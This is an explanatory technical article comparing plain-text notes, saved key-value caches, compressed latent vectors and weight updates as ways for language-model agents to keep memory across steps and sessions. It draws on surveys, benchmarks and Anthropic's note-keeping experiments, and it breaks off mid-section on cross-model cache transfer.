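# Latent, compressed-token and learned neural memory as alternatives to plain-text agent memory

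## Where a language-model agent can keep what it has learned

Agent memory is the part of an AI agent that carries information from one step of its work to later steps, and from one job to the next. The agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a web search or a terminal command. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the action and returns the result to the model as input for its next choice. Anthropic's developer guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop."

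Most agents remember by writing ordinary text (notes, summaries, logs) and reading it back later. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of explicit memory as the most common and most studied. Alternative methods store the same information in forms that a model can use directly but a person cannot read: saved internal states, learned vectors that stand in for long passages, or changes to the model's weights.

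### Why the context window is not enough

A language model keeps nothing from one session to the next. Anthropic wrote in a blog post, quoted by VentureBeat, that each new session of a long-running agent "begins with no memory of what came before". *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) imagines a debugging assistant that every Monday works out the directory layout again, rereads the same README, and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday.

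Within a session, the model has its context window, the text it can attend to at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The agent's loop fills this window because the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next, as Yang, Li and colleagues point out in *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026). If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call carries 200,000 tokens, and the hundred calls together carry about ten million. The extra consumption in a plain loop is quadratic, although Yang and colleagues describe it as exponential. A provider that keeps intermediate results between calls can avoid much of the recomputation.

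A larger context window is only a partial remedy. Anthropic reports that all models show "context rot" to varying degrees, recalling information in the window less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Du cites MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread over several sessions, where replacing an active memory with a long context alone cut task completion from over 80% to roughly 45%. The case for separate memory is weaker on self-contained coding tasks. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Wang, 2026) compared 176 matched settings of a coding harness across four models. Managing the context helped more as the window shrank, and most of the gain came from preventing runs from failing because they overflowed the window. An agent whose whole task fits in its window may need little separate memory until the next session.

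When a task's history no longer fits in the context window, the agent has to drop some of it. The usual method is compaction, which replaces the earlier history with something shorter so that the agent can go on working. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has the model summarise its own history, then continues with the summary and the five files it accessed most recently. Choosing what to keep is difficult. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes all the standard techniques as irreversible decisions made without knowing which tokens later turns will need. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) adds that an agent learning from experience also has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Du gives the example of a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly, which may survive one round of summarising but be gone by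 the third.

Du writes the agent loop, with memory in it, as two equations:

$$a_t=\pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ \mathcal{R}(M_t,x_t),\ g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1}=\mathcal{U}(M_t,x_t,a_t,o_t,r_t)$$

At step $t$, the model $\pi_\theta$ chooses an action $a_t$ based on its current input $x_t$, its goals $g_t$, and whatever the reading operation $\mathcal{R}$ fetches from the memory $M_t$. The operation $\mathcal{U}$ then updates the memory using the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ and any reward $r_t$. One bad write can mislead the agent for many steps. The equations don't specify what $M$ consists of, so it could be a text file, a set of vectors or the weights of a network.

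### One sentence on its way through a transformer

Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "the staging server moved to port 8443". A staging server is a machine where a team tests software before release, and a port is a number that identifies a program on that machine for network connections. The agent's model is a transformer, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017).

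A tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens. "Server" is probably one token, while "8443" may be one or several, depending on the tokenizer. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, and the model has a learned vector for each entry, called its input embedding. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, this vector had 512 numbers. The model adds a signal for the token's position to the embedding, then works only with vectors.

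The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every position draw information from other positions. The layer multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions packed into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

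where $d_k$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{T}$ scores each query against each key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors, the softmax turns them into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of the values. A layer does this several times in parallel, in separate "heads", and then passes each position through a small feed-forward network.

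Later in the session, the model must complete a command that so far ends with "connect to staging on port". In the simplest picture, the query at the last position scores highly against the key at "8443", so the value stored there dominates the weighted sum. After the last layer, a linear map and another softmax turn the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and "8443" gets one of the highest. A real model spreads this computation over many heads and layers, but the principle is the same.

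Text-generating transformers also mask attention so that no position can draw on later ones. The keys and values at "8443" therefore depend only on the tokens up to that point and stay the same as the text grows. This allows the system to store the keys and values of every token it has processed in a key-value (KV) cache. For each new token, it computes only that token's query, keys and values, and compares the query with the stored keys. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole preceding text again for every token it generates.

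Above the first layer, a token's cached entries also reflect the text before it. The entries at "8443", for example, include information from "staging" and "server", and the same sentence after a different opening gives different numbers. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, describe the whole process as moving from an explicit space of words into a continuous, latent space and back. They note that people cannot easily interpret the individual dimensions of these vectors.

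None of this changes the weights, the model's learned matrices. Once the session ends and the system clears the cache, the model is the same as it was before the user mentioned the port.

### Four places to keep the port number

The agent can keep the sentence as text by writing it to a notes file. To read it back, the harness puts the line into the context window, where the model computes the keys and values again. Anyone with a text editor can change 8443 to 9443 or delete the line, although copies may survive elsewhere. For instance, Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps an append-only log of each session outside the context window so that the harness can recover what compaction removed.

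A large collection of notes needs a search step, and the standard method is retrieval by vector similarity. A separate encoder turns each note into a single vector (also an "embedding", but of a passage instead of a token) and does the same with the query. The system returns the notes whose vectors $d$ lie closest to the query's vector $q$, often by the cosine of the angle between them, $q\cdot d/(\lVert q\rVert\lVert d\rVert)$. According to Du, such stores scale to millions of records and can find what is most similar to a query, but not what caused what. A user who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but a different note may be more similar to the question. The vectors serve only as an index, and the model still receives the notes as text.

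The agent can also keep what it has learned as input vectors. The model's first layer accepts any vector of the right length, even one that matches no word in the vocabulary. A trained compressor can therefore turn the sentence, or fifty pages around it, into a few vectors that replace the text in the input. The model processes them like ordinary embeddings, computing keys and values from them at every layer. No one can find the port number's digits in such a vector and overwrite them, so correcting the number means running the compressor again on corrected text. Deleting the vector removes the port number and everything else the vector encodes.

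A model computes keys and values whenever it reads text, so the system only has to save them. When it loads them back, later queries attend to them as if the model had just read the sentence. The cache takes far more storage than the text. Changing the port is awkward because the model used "8443" when it computed the entries for later tokens, so a faithful correction means recomputing the cache from that token onwards. Deleting only the entries at "8443" can leave traces of the number in later entries, though erasing the whole cache is simple.

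Finally, the port number can go into the weights. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new text, and each gradient step shifts the weights slightly so that "8443" becomes more probable after "the staging server is on port". The model then needs no lookup, because it uses the altered weights in every computation. But the fact has no separate location where it can be edited, so changing or deleting it takes more training, which may affect whatever else those weights encode. Hu and colleagues consider storage in the original weights hard to update and prone to overwriting older memories. They recommend it for broad domain knowledge over short personal facts, which suggests it is a poor fit for a port number.

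Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights that must be trained. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the layer computes with $W+BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, and $B$ and $A$ share an inner dimension of 8, the adapter has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in $W$. An operator can keep a separate adapter for each user or project, and can undo an adapter's changes by unloading it.

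Distillation concerns what the training aims at. It trains a student model to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher. To move a note into weights, the teacher sees the note and the student does not:

$$\min_\theta\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid \text{note},x)\ \big\|\ p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. If the training succeeds, the student answers as though the note were in its context. The teacher and student can be copies of the same model.

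### Three forms of memory and a disputed border

Hu and colleagues sort memories into three forms. Token-level memory consists of explicit, discrete units that people and programs can inspect and revise from outside the model. It includes image tokens and audio frames as well as text. Parametric memory is stored in parameters, either the model's original ones or those of added modules such as LoRA adapters. Latent memory is stored in internal representations such as KV caches, hidden states and learned embeddings. Despite their names, "gist tokens", "memory tokens" and "soft tokens" are vectors and belong to latent memory.

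Yang and colleagues use nearly the same words with a different border. Applying the two surveys' definitions to the main approaches gives this:

| Approach | What the agent keeps | Hu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-text notes, with or without vector search | Words | Token-level | Textual |
| Saved KV cache | Keys and values of every token | Latent | Latent |
| Compact cache | A smaller set of keys and values | Latent | Latent |
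| Compressed tokens | A few learned vectors in place of a passage | Latent | Latent |
| User vector | One or a few vectors per person | Latent | Latent |
| Memory pool | A persistent store of vectors | Latent | Parametric |
| Neural memory | Weights of a small network that trains while the model reads | Latent | Parametric |
| Fine-tuning and adapters | Weights of the model or of an added module | Parametric | Parametric, if in a separate module |

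The surveys disagree about how to classify systems such as MemoryLLM, which keeps a fixed-size pool of memory vectors inside its layers, and Titans, which contains a small network that keeps training as text comes in. Hu and colleagues argue that such methods depend on trained modules but that the memory the model works with is still a latent representation. Yang and colleagues classify them only by where the information is stored. Hu and colleagues' view seems to fit MemoryLLM better, since its pool consists of vectors, while Yang and colleagues' view seems to fit Titans better, since it carries a set of weights from one passage to the next. Hu and colleagues' own table of methods also lists Titans that way.

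The distinction between "LLM memory" and agent memory matters more for judging the evidence. Hu and colleagues place most methods that rewrite a cache, or extend it with an external store, under LLM memory, because they rarely persist across tasks or let an agent decide what to write. Yet the same survey lists several of them under latent memory. This inconsistency reflects the field, where many latent methods grew out of work on long documents that a model reads once and then answers questions about. An agent that acts, makes mistakes and revises its beliefs over weeks places different demands on memory.

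### Where the positions part

*A Survey on the Memory Mechanism of Large Language Model based Agents* (2024) already noted that text is easier to interpret, extend and edit, while continuous vectors pack more information into the same space. Yu and colleagues add that most words in a text serve grammar and continuity more than substance. That may be true of a rambling transcript, but it is a weak argument for compressing "the staging server moved to port 8443", where losing one digit makes the memory useless. Exact recall is therefore a fair test of any compressed form. Hu and colleagues say in their overview that latent memory has "minimal information loss", but elsewhere they warn that generated states can lose information, drift, and accumulate errors as the agent reads and rewrites them.

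Recalling a fact is also easier than reasoning with it. If another memory records that the office firewall blocks every port above 8000, the agent should infer that staging is now unreachable from the office, which is not written in either memory. An agent using a compressed state might answer a question about either fact and still fail to make that inference.

The forms of memory differ in what resources they use and when. Text takes little storage, but the model has to process it again whenever it comes back without its cache. Vectors and caches reduce that processing but take more storage, and often require training a compressor. Learning in the weights requires gradient steps. Which form uses the fewest resources overall depends on how often the agent reads a memory before it goes out of date, which can happen within a day for a detail such as a port number.

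Hu and colleagues note that when memory is stored as text, a person can trace an agent's decision back to a particular entry. They count the unreadability of latent memory as a form of privacy protection, but this protection is weak because anyone who can load the state into the model can ask the model for the stored information.

The widest disagreement is over whether an agent has to change its weights to acquire lasting general abilities, or can get most of the benefit from well-kept files and a model that reads them well. A note about port 8443 gives the agent a fact but doesn't make it any better at deploying software. After a hundred deployments, a human engineer has habits and hunches that would be hard to write down. Hu and colleagues consider parametric memory the natural place for general abilities of that sort.

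## The case for plain-text notes

Developers can search, correct or delete an agent's plain-text notes with ordinary tools and record every change with version-control software. They can also give the notes to another vendor's model, whereas a saved cache is useful only to the model that computed it.

Supporters of plain text also argue that notes work with new models without conversion or retraining. A model that reads more carefully gets more from the same file, and it should also write better notes. A team that builds a special memory mechanism for today's model therefore has to compete with what next year's model can do with text files.

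### How agents keep notes in 2026

Anthropic supported this position in detail in *The components of agent memory*, published in November 2026. The company defines agent memory as only what Claude, its family of models, learns from experience and keeps from one session to the next. According to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), an account of the article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, this definition excludes changes to the weights, whatever a model picks up within a single conversation, and compaction. The experiments therefore compare ways of keeping text with one another, or with keeping nothing, so they can't show whether text beats a latent memory.

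Anthropic divides the text into four layers, as 박정환 (2026) explains for Korean developers in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*. The lowest layer is transcripts, the raw logs of what the user asked and what the agent did and observed. The second is notes, which hold the rules, plans and observations that the agent judged worth keeping. The third is wikis, linked pages that gather what the agent knows about a topic. The top layer is a short text that the harness loads at the start of every session, so the agent has it without searching. Claude Code, for example, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md, which works as an index to the rest of the memory.

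A process called dreaming revises these layers between sessions. A model rereads the transcripts, checks the notes against them, merges duplicates and moves details to lower layers. In Anthropic's developer service, according to the newsletter *Agentic AI*, a dream takes an existing memory store and up to 100 past sessions and produces a separate, revised store. The original is unchanged, so an operator can discard a bad revision. OpenAI shipped a version in 2026. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) credits an earlier product, Nous Research's Hermes Agent, with pioneering the approach.

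### Do better models keep better notes?

Anthropic tested this with a database task from Continual Learning Bench, a set of long tasks in which memory should help. Claude queries a database to answer a series of questions, sees the correct answer after each one, and may then write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only a memory folder carries over.

The most useful notes came when the model recorded a wrong answer, proposed an explanation, tested it and wrote down the resulting rule. 机器之心 describes how far each model got. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of untested guesses. Opus 4.7 combined its notes into one reference document and marked which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete all four steps, and most of its entries gave a rule and the reason for trusting it.

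Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without it. 박정환 reports that Sonnet 5.5 went from 0.644 to 0.833, and Opus 5 from 0.564 to about 0.82. The two newer models started higher but finished only slightly ahead of Opus 5, so they gained less from their notes. These results therefore support the argument about the future less than they first appear to, although a model that starts higher also has less room to improve.

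The generations differ more clearly in how much help they need. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering in less than half of cases, while Sonnet 5 did so nine times out of ten without any prompting. Adding an instruction to read the notes and test its guesses nearly doubled Sonnet 4.6's score. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) seems to describe the same experiment when it reports that an older model rose from 0.364 to 0.641. A fixed rule could harm the performance of stronger models. When Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, they lost most of the benefit of memory.

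Anthropic also had models play the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, the older Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file at the top level, and had earned four badges. Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character, and these files kept going out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded plans and tested rules, and left out anything the screen would show, such as its money and position. After failing seven times to catch a weak Pokémon, it wrote a note to change the timing of its button presses after three failures.

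The badges are poor evidence for the value of the notes, because Fable 5 is a much stronger model and would probably have played better even without notes. The files do show that models have become better at choosing what to write down.

### What dreaming adds

The Pokémon runs also include a case where a wrong note was corrected. Claude had noted that a building it used as a landmark was east of a mountain, when it was on the west side. It marked the mountain as crossed, fell down a one-way slope three times, and never reached the next city. Anthropic then ran a dreaming pass over the same folder, in which the model compared the note with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. In the new run, Claude crossed the mountain and reached the city. This is a single case, but the correction depended on the note and the log that contradicted it both being text, which the model could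 compare line by line.

A larger experiment used about 350,000 internal documents (about 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May 2026. Over 128 dreaming sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote linked wiki pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Anthropic then graded Claude's answers to 25 questions about the collection. Claude met 48% of the grading criteria with the finished wiki alone, 53% with search alone, and 61% with both.

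The combination also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. Whether the wiki saves tokens overall depends on how many questions people ask. If each of the 128 sessions used 200,000 tokens (an invented figure), it would take 1,280 questions to save as many tokens as the sessions used.

A wiki seems to help most when an answer is spread across documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which required several files, Claude met 87% of the grading criteria with a wiki and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, where a single document often contained what the graders wanted, the wiki did not clearly help. In a third, Claude expanded ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a 203-kilobyte wiki instead of summarising them.

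### When the facts change

Notes go stale, and an agent may trust them anyway. A week after Bronsdon cleared a vendor's approval, his agent told him it was still pending. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage this can do. In its main test, an agent chooses a tool for each task, and a hidden rule determines which tool works. Partway through, the rule reverses. During the full reversal, an agent with append-only memory, which never retires old entries, succeeded on 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for an agent with no memory.

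The reason is simple to state. Let $\xi$ be the probability that a search returns the stale entry, $\eta$ the probability that the agent follows it, and $b$ the benefit of the entries that are still correct. Memory does more harm than good when

$$\xi\eta>b$$

If the old port number comes up half the time and the agent follows it in 80% of those cases, the stale note alone adds 40 percentage points of error.

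The remedy that Zhou and colleagues propose, TEPA, files each observation under a key (for example, "staging port") with a value ("8443"). It counts the later outcomes that support an entry, $s$, and those that contradict it, $f$, and estimates the chance that the entry is still valid as

$$q=\frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

TEPA retires an entry when $q$ falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or sooner if recent outcomes strongly contradict it. Retired entries go to an archive that people can inspect but ordinary searches exclude. TEPA succeeded on 95.0% of tasks during the reversal, and most of its errors came in the first few trials, before enough contrary evidence had built up. Results were nearly the same when the agent ran real tools on real files.

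The 21% comes from a test without a language model, although Bronsdon's newsletter, which a memory vendor sponsors, presents it as the score of "an agent". A deterministic program acted on whatever the memory returned, so it couldn't respond to an old date on a note or investigate why a connection kept failing. A capable model might do both, which would lower $\eta$.

Zhou and colleagues did use a live model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on a benchmark of questions about facts that change. With append-only memory, 58.3% of its answers were correct, compared with 89.0% when the old value was overwritten, the same as with TEPA. Overwriting is enough when someone states the new fact explicitly. In the tool test, overwriting did no better than append-only memory because it recorded only successful actions, so the old entry remained until the agent happened to find a tool that worked. In the staging-server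 example, the update is easy if a user announces the new port, but an agent that only sees its connections refused has to work out that the note is wrong.

TEPA needs facts that fit under clear keys, and it scored only 4.0% on questions that required combining several facts. In another test, where user preferences changed, its fuller version did no better overall than having no memory, although append-only memory did far worse after the preferences reversed.

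### Finding a note and acting on it

A correct note doesn't help an agent that never sees it. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a benchmark called Continual-ARC. The framework picked six memory entries before it saw each task, and it included the right rule only 40 of the 154 times a puzzle with a stored rule came back.

More elaborate memory systems try to solve this with graphs of facts, reflection steps and rules for replacing old entries. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAG in a Trenchcoat*, asked how much of that machinery is necessary. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means searching a collection and putting the results into the model's context. Their deliberately simple system, BRIDGE, cuts conversations into blocks of up to about 2,000 tokens. A model writes a note on each block, and BRIDGE stores the note together with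 the original text. For each query it ranks the blocks twice, by vector similarity and by keywords, and combines the two ranks $r$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{vector}}}+\frac{1}{60+r_{\text{keyword}}}$$

A block ranked third on both lists scores 0.032, higher than a block ranked first on one list and fortieth on the other (0.026). The model receives the ten highest-scoring blocks in chronological order, three as original text and seven as notes.

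On LongMemEval-S, a standard test of recall from long conversations, BRIDGE scored 1.4 points below the best published system, which is within the margin of error. On EverMemBench, it scored about six points above the best other memory system but 7.1 points below a model that read the entire history. Liu and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't be used to distinguish simple memory systems from complex ones.

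They then built tests in which the agent has to use a memory that the request never mentions. In one scenario, a user remarks while discussing an incident that every public endpoint (an address where outside programs can send requests) needs a limit on how often programs can call it. Sessions later, the user asks for a new password-reset endpoint. The answer passes only if it includes the limit. The comparison below is with LangMem, which extracts separate facts from conversations, and with a strong model that reads the full history.

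| What the agent must do | BRIDGE | LangMem | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a rule mentioned once | 35% | 80% | 90% |
| Avoid a banned method | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Follow a coding style shown only by example | 81% | 47% | 95% |
| Follow a procedure shown only by example | 88% | 55% | 84% |
| Keep applying a rule over five turns | 40% | 75% | 95% |

A fact extractor stores a stated rule as a separate entry but has nothing to extract when a pattern is never stated. Each test had only 20 model-written scenarios, so Liu and colleagues don't interpret differences under about 15 points.

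BRIDGE retrieved the block with the rule in all 20 scenarios, and in 12 of its 13 failures the model had the user's original words in its context. In a separate run, adding a step that copied standing rules to the top of the context raised the pass rate from 52.6% to 94.7%, with no change to what BRIDGE stored or retrieved. Minimal text memory is therefore enough for looking things up, and better presentation largely solved the harder problem of getting the model to act on a rule. The fix has drawbacks, because longer instruction files reduce compliance, according to Claude Code's documentation, and a memory that applies its rules unprompted will also apply outdated ones.

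### Lost details and repeated reading

There is good evidence that summaries lose details an agent later needs. When Liu and colleagues removed the original text from the model's input in BRIDGE, accuracy on questions about the assistant's own earlier statements fell by 30.2 points. In one of Anthropic's legal tasks, several agents wrote contract terms into a shared table, overwrote one another and left terms out, and the resulting brief covered 41 of 57 required facts. Lorica reports that the wiki captured all 57 after a redesign gave each contract its own page and quoted its terms word for word. Both results favour keeping the original words available, which a text system can do on inexpensive disk storage. The agent still has to realise that its summary is missing something before it checks the original.

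An agent uses tokens every time it reads its notes. BRIDGE adds roughly 5,000 to 7,000 tokens to each query, 17 to 154 times fewer than the full history would. Claude Code's 25-kilobyte limit is about 6,000 tokens, at four characters per token. A file of that size adds about 600,000 input tokens over a session of 100 model calls. Keeping the KV cache between calls avoids most of the repeated processing, but only until the notes at the top of the prompt change.

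## The case for saving the model's key-value cache

Whenever an agent rereads 100,000 tokens of its own history, the model recomputes the keys and values for those tokens. Supporters of saved caches want the system to store them and load them when the agent needs the history again.

A saved cache also leaves nothing out. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) states that restoring a session's cache and adding a question is mathematically identical to processing the session and the question from scratch, provided the model, preceding text, token positions and numerical settings are the same. Small rounding differences can still appear on real hardware.

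By the same argument, a cache can't produce better answers than the model would give after rereading the text. It only saves time and computing power. To support their design, Kfir and Kfir cite an experiment in which a system answered 67.4% of the LongMemEval-S questions from verbatim pieces of conversation, but only 45.4% from facts a model had extracted. That is a good reason to keep the original words, but a folder of transcripts keeps them too.

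### Looking up old keys and values

Before today's agents, *Memorizing Transformers* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2022) gave a transformer an external store of keys and values. The model read books, mathematics papers and code repositories 512 tokens at a time. After each piece, the system added the new keys and values to the store and dropped the oldest when the store was full.

In a 12-layer model, only the ninth layer used the store. It attended to the nearby text in the usual way, but it also searched the store for the 32 keys closest to each query (a k-nearest-neighbour, or kNN, lookup) and attended to those. A learned gate then mixed the two results:

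$$g=\sigma(b),\qquad V=g\,V_{\text{memory}}+(1-g)\,V_{\text{local}}$$

Each attention head learns one number $b$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a weight $g$ between 0 and 1. Most heads learned to rely almost entirely on the store.

A store of 8,192 tokens lowered the model's perplexity on code from 3.05 to 2.09, and on long web pages from 17.20 to 14.42. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. On mathematics papers, a model with this store matched one with five times as many parameters, and larger stores kept helping up to 262,000 tokens. The gains came mostly from rare words, such as proper names and function names, that first appeared far back in the text. Wu and colleagues checked ten cases in which the model had to name a lemma in a formal proof, and in eight of them it had looked up the lemma's body. Summaries tend to lose details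 such as these names and lemmas.

The system still emptied the store before each new document, so its memory covered only one document at a time. Stored entries also became outdated during training because the weights that had produced them kept changing. LongMem, a successor from 2023, avoids this by freezing the model that writes the store and training a separate side network to read it. Both approaches require training a model to use the lookup. An existing model can learn this fairly quickly. One of Wu and colleagues' models gained 85% of the benefit after extra training equal to 4% of the original steps.

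### How serving systems reuse a cache

The systems that run language models for customers use a simpler method that needs no training. They reload the whole cache of an earlier prompt into an unmodified model.

Suppose a coding agent has a 50,000-token prompt containing instructions, tool definitions and a transcript, and then receives a 500-token test result. The server finds that the first 50,000 tokens of the new prompt match a prompt it has cached. It loads their keys and values, computes new ones only for the last 500 tokens, and begins generating. It then saves the longer cache for the next step. Engineers call this prefix caching because only an unchanged beginning counts as a match.

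Comparing long prompts token by token would be slow. According to the *Prompt caching* guide, Anthropic's service stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the prompt up to a marked point. If a new prompt has no match at its marked point, the service checks earlier positions for a hash that a previous request saved.

Caches soon fill the memory of the GPU, the processor that runs the model, so the system moves them to the computer's main memory, then to a local disk, and finally to remote storage. *LMCache* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source software for this. Popular inference engines scatter a cache across GPU memory in pages of 16 tokens per layer, and moving such small pieces wastes bandwidth. In one measurement the paper cites, transfers of 64 kilobytes reached 4 gigabytes per second, while transfers of 16 megabytes reached 49. LMCache therefore groups pages into chunks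 of 256 tokens. It also loads the second layer's cache while the model computes the first layer. In tests on tasks such as repeated questions about a document, LMCache cut the delay before the first token by a factor of 1.9 to 8.1 compared with four alternatives.

The savings are larger on slow hardware. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Agent Memory Below the Prompt*, ran several agents on a laptop with 24 gigabytes of memory and saved each agent's cache to disk. Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, took 15.7 seconds to process 4,000 tokens of history but 0.6 seconds to start answering from a saved cache. With 32,000 tokens, the times were 172 seconds and 1.8 seconds. The caches also survived a restart. Shkolnikov estimates that a data-centre GPU would process the 4,000 tokens in about 0.4 seconds, so a saved cache makes little difference there for short histories.

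Most agents also inefficiently resend their full transcript at every step. *PACE* (2026) keeps the session open inside the inference engine, so the agent sends only its new messages. When the cache outgrows its budget, the system moves some entries to main memory, and from there to local or remote storage. Before each step, a planner predicts which of these entries the agent will need, and the system loads them back.

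### What commercial services keep, and for how long

The large providers now sell prefix caching as a standard feature. The prices below are multiples of the normal price of an input token.

| Provider | Minimum lifetime | Price to write | Price to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5 minutes or 1 hour | 1.25 or 2 | 0.025 to 0.1, depending on the model |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.6 and later) | 30 minutes or 12 hours | 1.25 or 2.5 | 0.05 or 0.1, depending on the model |

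On both services, reading a cache extends its lifetime at no extra charge, though OpenAI guarantees only 30 more minutes after each read. Anthropic keeps caches only in memory, whereas Microsoft's *prompt caching* guide describes an option that moves them to storage attached to the GPU for up to 24 hours.

Given these lifetimes, an agent that waits ten minutes for a test to finish can resume from the cache under OpenAI's default setting but probably not under Anthropic's. If it waits from Friday to Monday, the model will almost certainly have to process the whole transcript again on either service. The provider can safely delete the cache because the developer still has the text. Commercial caching therefore makes plain-text memory cheaper to reread within a working session but doesn't replace it.

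### How much space a cache takes

In a standard transformer, each token takes up

$$\text{bytes per token}=2\times L\times H\times d\times b$$

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ the number of key-value heads in each layer, $d$ the length of each key or value, and $b$ the number of bytes per number. A model with 36 layers, 8 heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes per token. A history of 100,000 tokens then takes about 14.7 gigabytes. The same history as text takes roughly 400 kilobytes, about 37,000 times less.

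This figure depends heavily on the model's design. Kfir and Kfir calculate 327,680 bytes per token for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 31,104 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The DeepSeek model stores one compressed vector per token in each layer, from which it can rebuild the keys and values of every head. Storing each number less precisely also shrinks the cache. Shkolnikov used about 4 bits per number instead of 16, which would reduce the 14.7 gigabytes to 4.1. Perplexity changed by −0.7% to +3.0% across three models. A compact cache, which holds fewer keys and values, can shrink the total much further.

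Kfir and Kfir propose saving the cache of every conversation between a person and an assistant. At the 30,000 tokens a day they assume, the cache from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would take up 1.44 terabytes a year, compared with 49 megabytes for the text. A few hard disks could hold that, but using the saved caches is harder than storing them. The basic version of the design has no search step. The system loads each past session separately, adds the user's question, generates a short answer, and then combines the answers from all the sessions.

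At 5 gigabytes per second, loading a year of sessions would take almost five minutes per question. Twenty days of sessions would load in 16 seconds, but generating the 300 short answers would then take more than ten minutes one at a time, or about two seconds on hardware that could generate them all at once. Kfir and Kfir therefore allow an ordinary text search to choose the sessions first, which brings back the retrieval step that the basic design avoids. These figures are all estimates, and Kfir and Kfir have not yet measured how good the answers are.

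Separate caches also make it harder to connect facts. If a user mentioned port 8443 in one session and the firewall rule against ports above 8000 in another, neither cache contains both. The system may detect the conflict when it combines the answers from the two caches. Otherwise, it has to fetch the text of both sessions for the model to read together.

### Why one early edit spoils the rest

Correcting the port number in a cache means recomputing every entry after it. If the agent's notes are at the top of its prompt and the number is token 3,000 of 100,000, changing one digit invalidates the remaining 97,000 entries.

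Adding or removing text causes a second problem in the many models that use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each key by an angle that depends on the token's position. If someone inserts a line at the top, all the later cached keys have the wrong angle. A program can correct the rotation exactly, but the later keys and values still don't reflect the new line.

Trivial differences can prevent a cache match. A timestamp at the start of the prompt prevents any later text from matching. In Anthropic's service, changing one tool's description invalidates the entire cache. Some programming languages, such as Go and Swift, write the fields of a tool call in random order, which alone can prevent a match.

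The usual ways of managing an agent's memory also conflict with caching. Compaction replaces the history, so the new prompt no longer matches the old one. Cutting off old messages has the same effect, and companies using LMCache found that it could halve the share of tokens they could reuse. OpenAI advises developers to append new messages and leave earlier ones unchanged. An agent following that advice would correct the port by adding a message with the new number. The cache stays valid, but both numbers remain in the context, which creates the stale-entry problem that Zhou and colleagues measured in append-only notes.

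### Repairing a cache or handing it to another model

Some researchers accept small errors, compared with a full reading of the text, so that they can reuse more of the cache. *CacheBlend* (2024) joins the caches of passages that the model processed separately, such as several documents from a search. In each layer, it recomputes the keys and values of the small share of tokens whose stored entries differ most from what a full reading would give, and it reuses the rest.

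A harder problem is moving a cache between models. *A Universal Context-Reuse Layer for Cross-Model KV Sharing* (2026) lists what can differ: the number of layers, the attention structure, the tokenizer and the learned representation itself. Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, studied the easier case of models of different sizes from the same family. For each layer of the receiving model, they select the layers of the source model that predict it best, remove the position-dependent rotation from the keys, and fit a linear map:

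$$W=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

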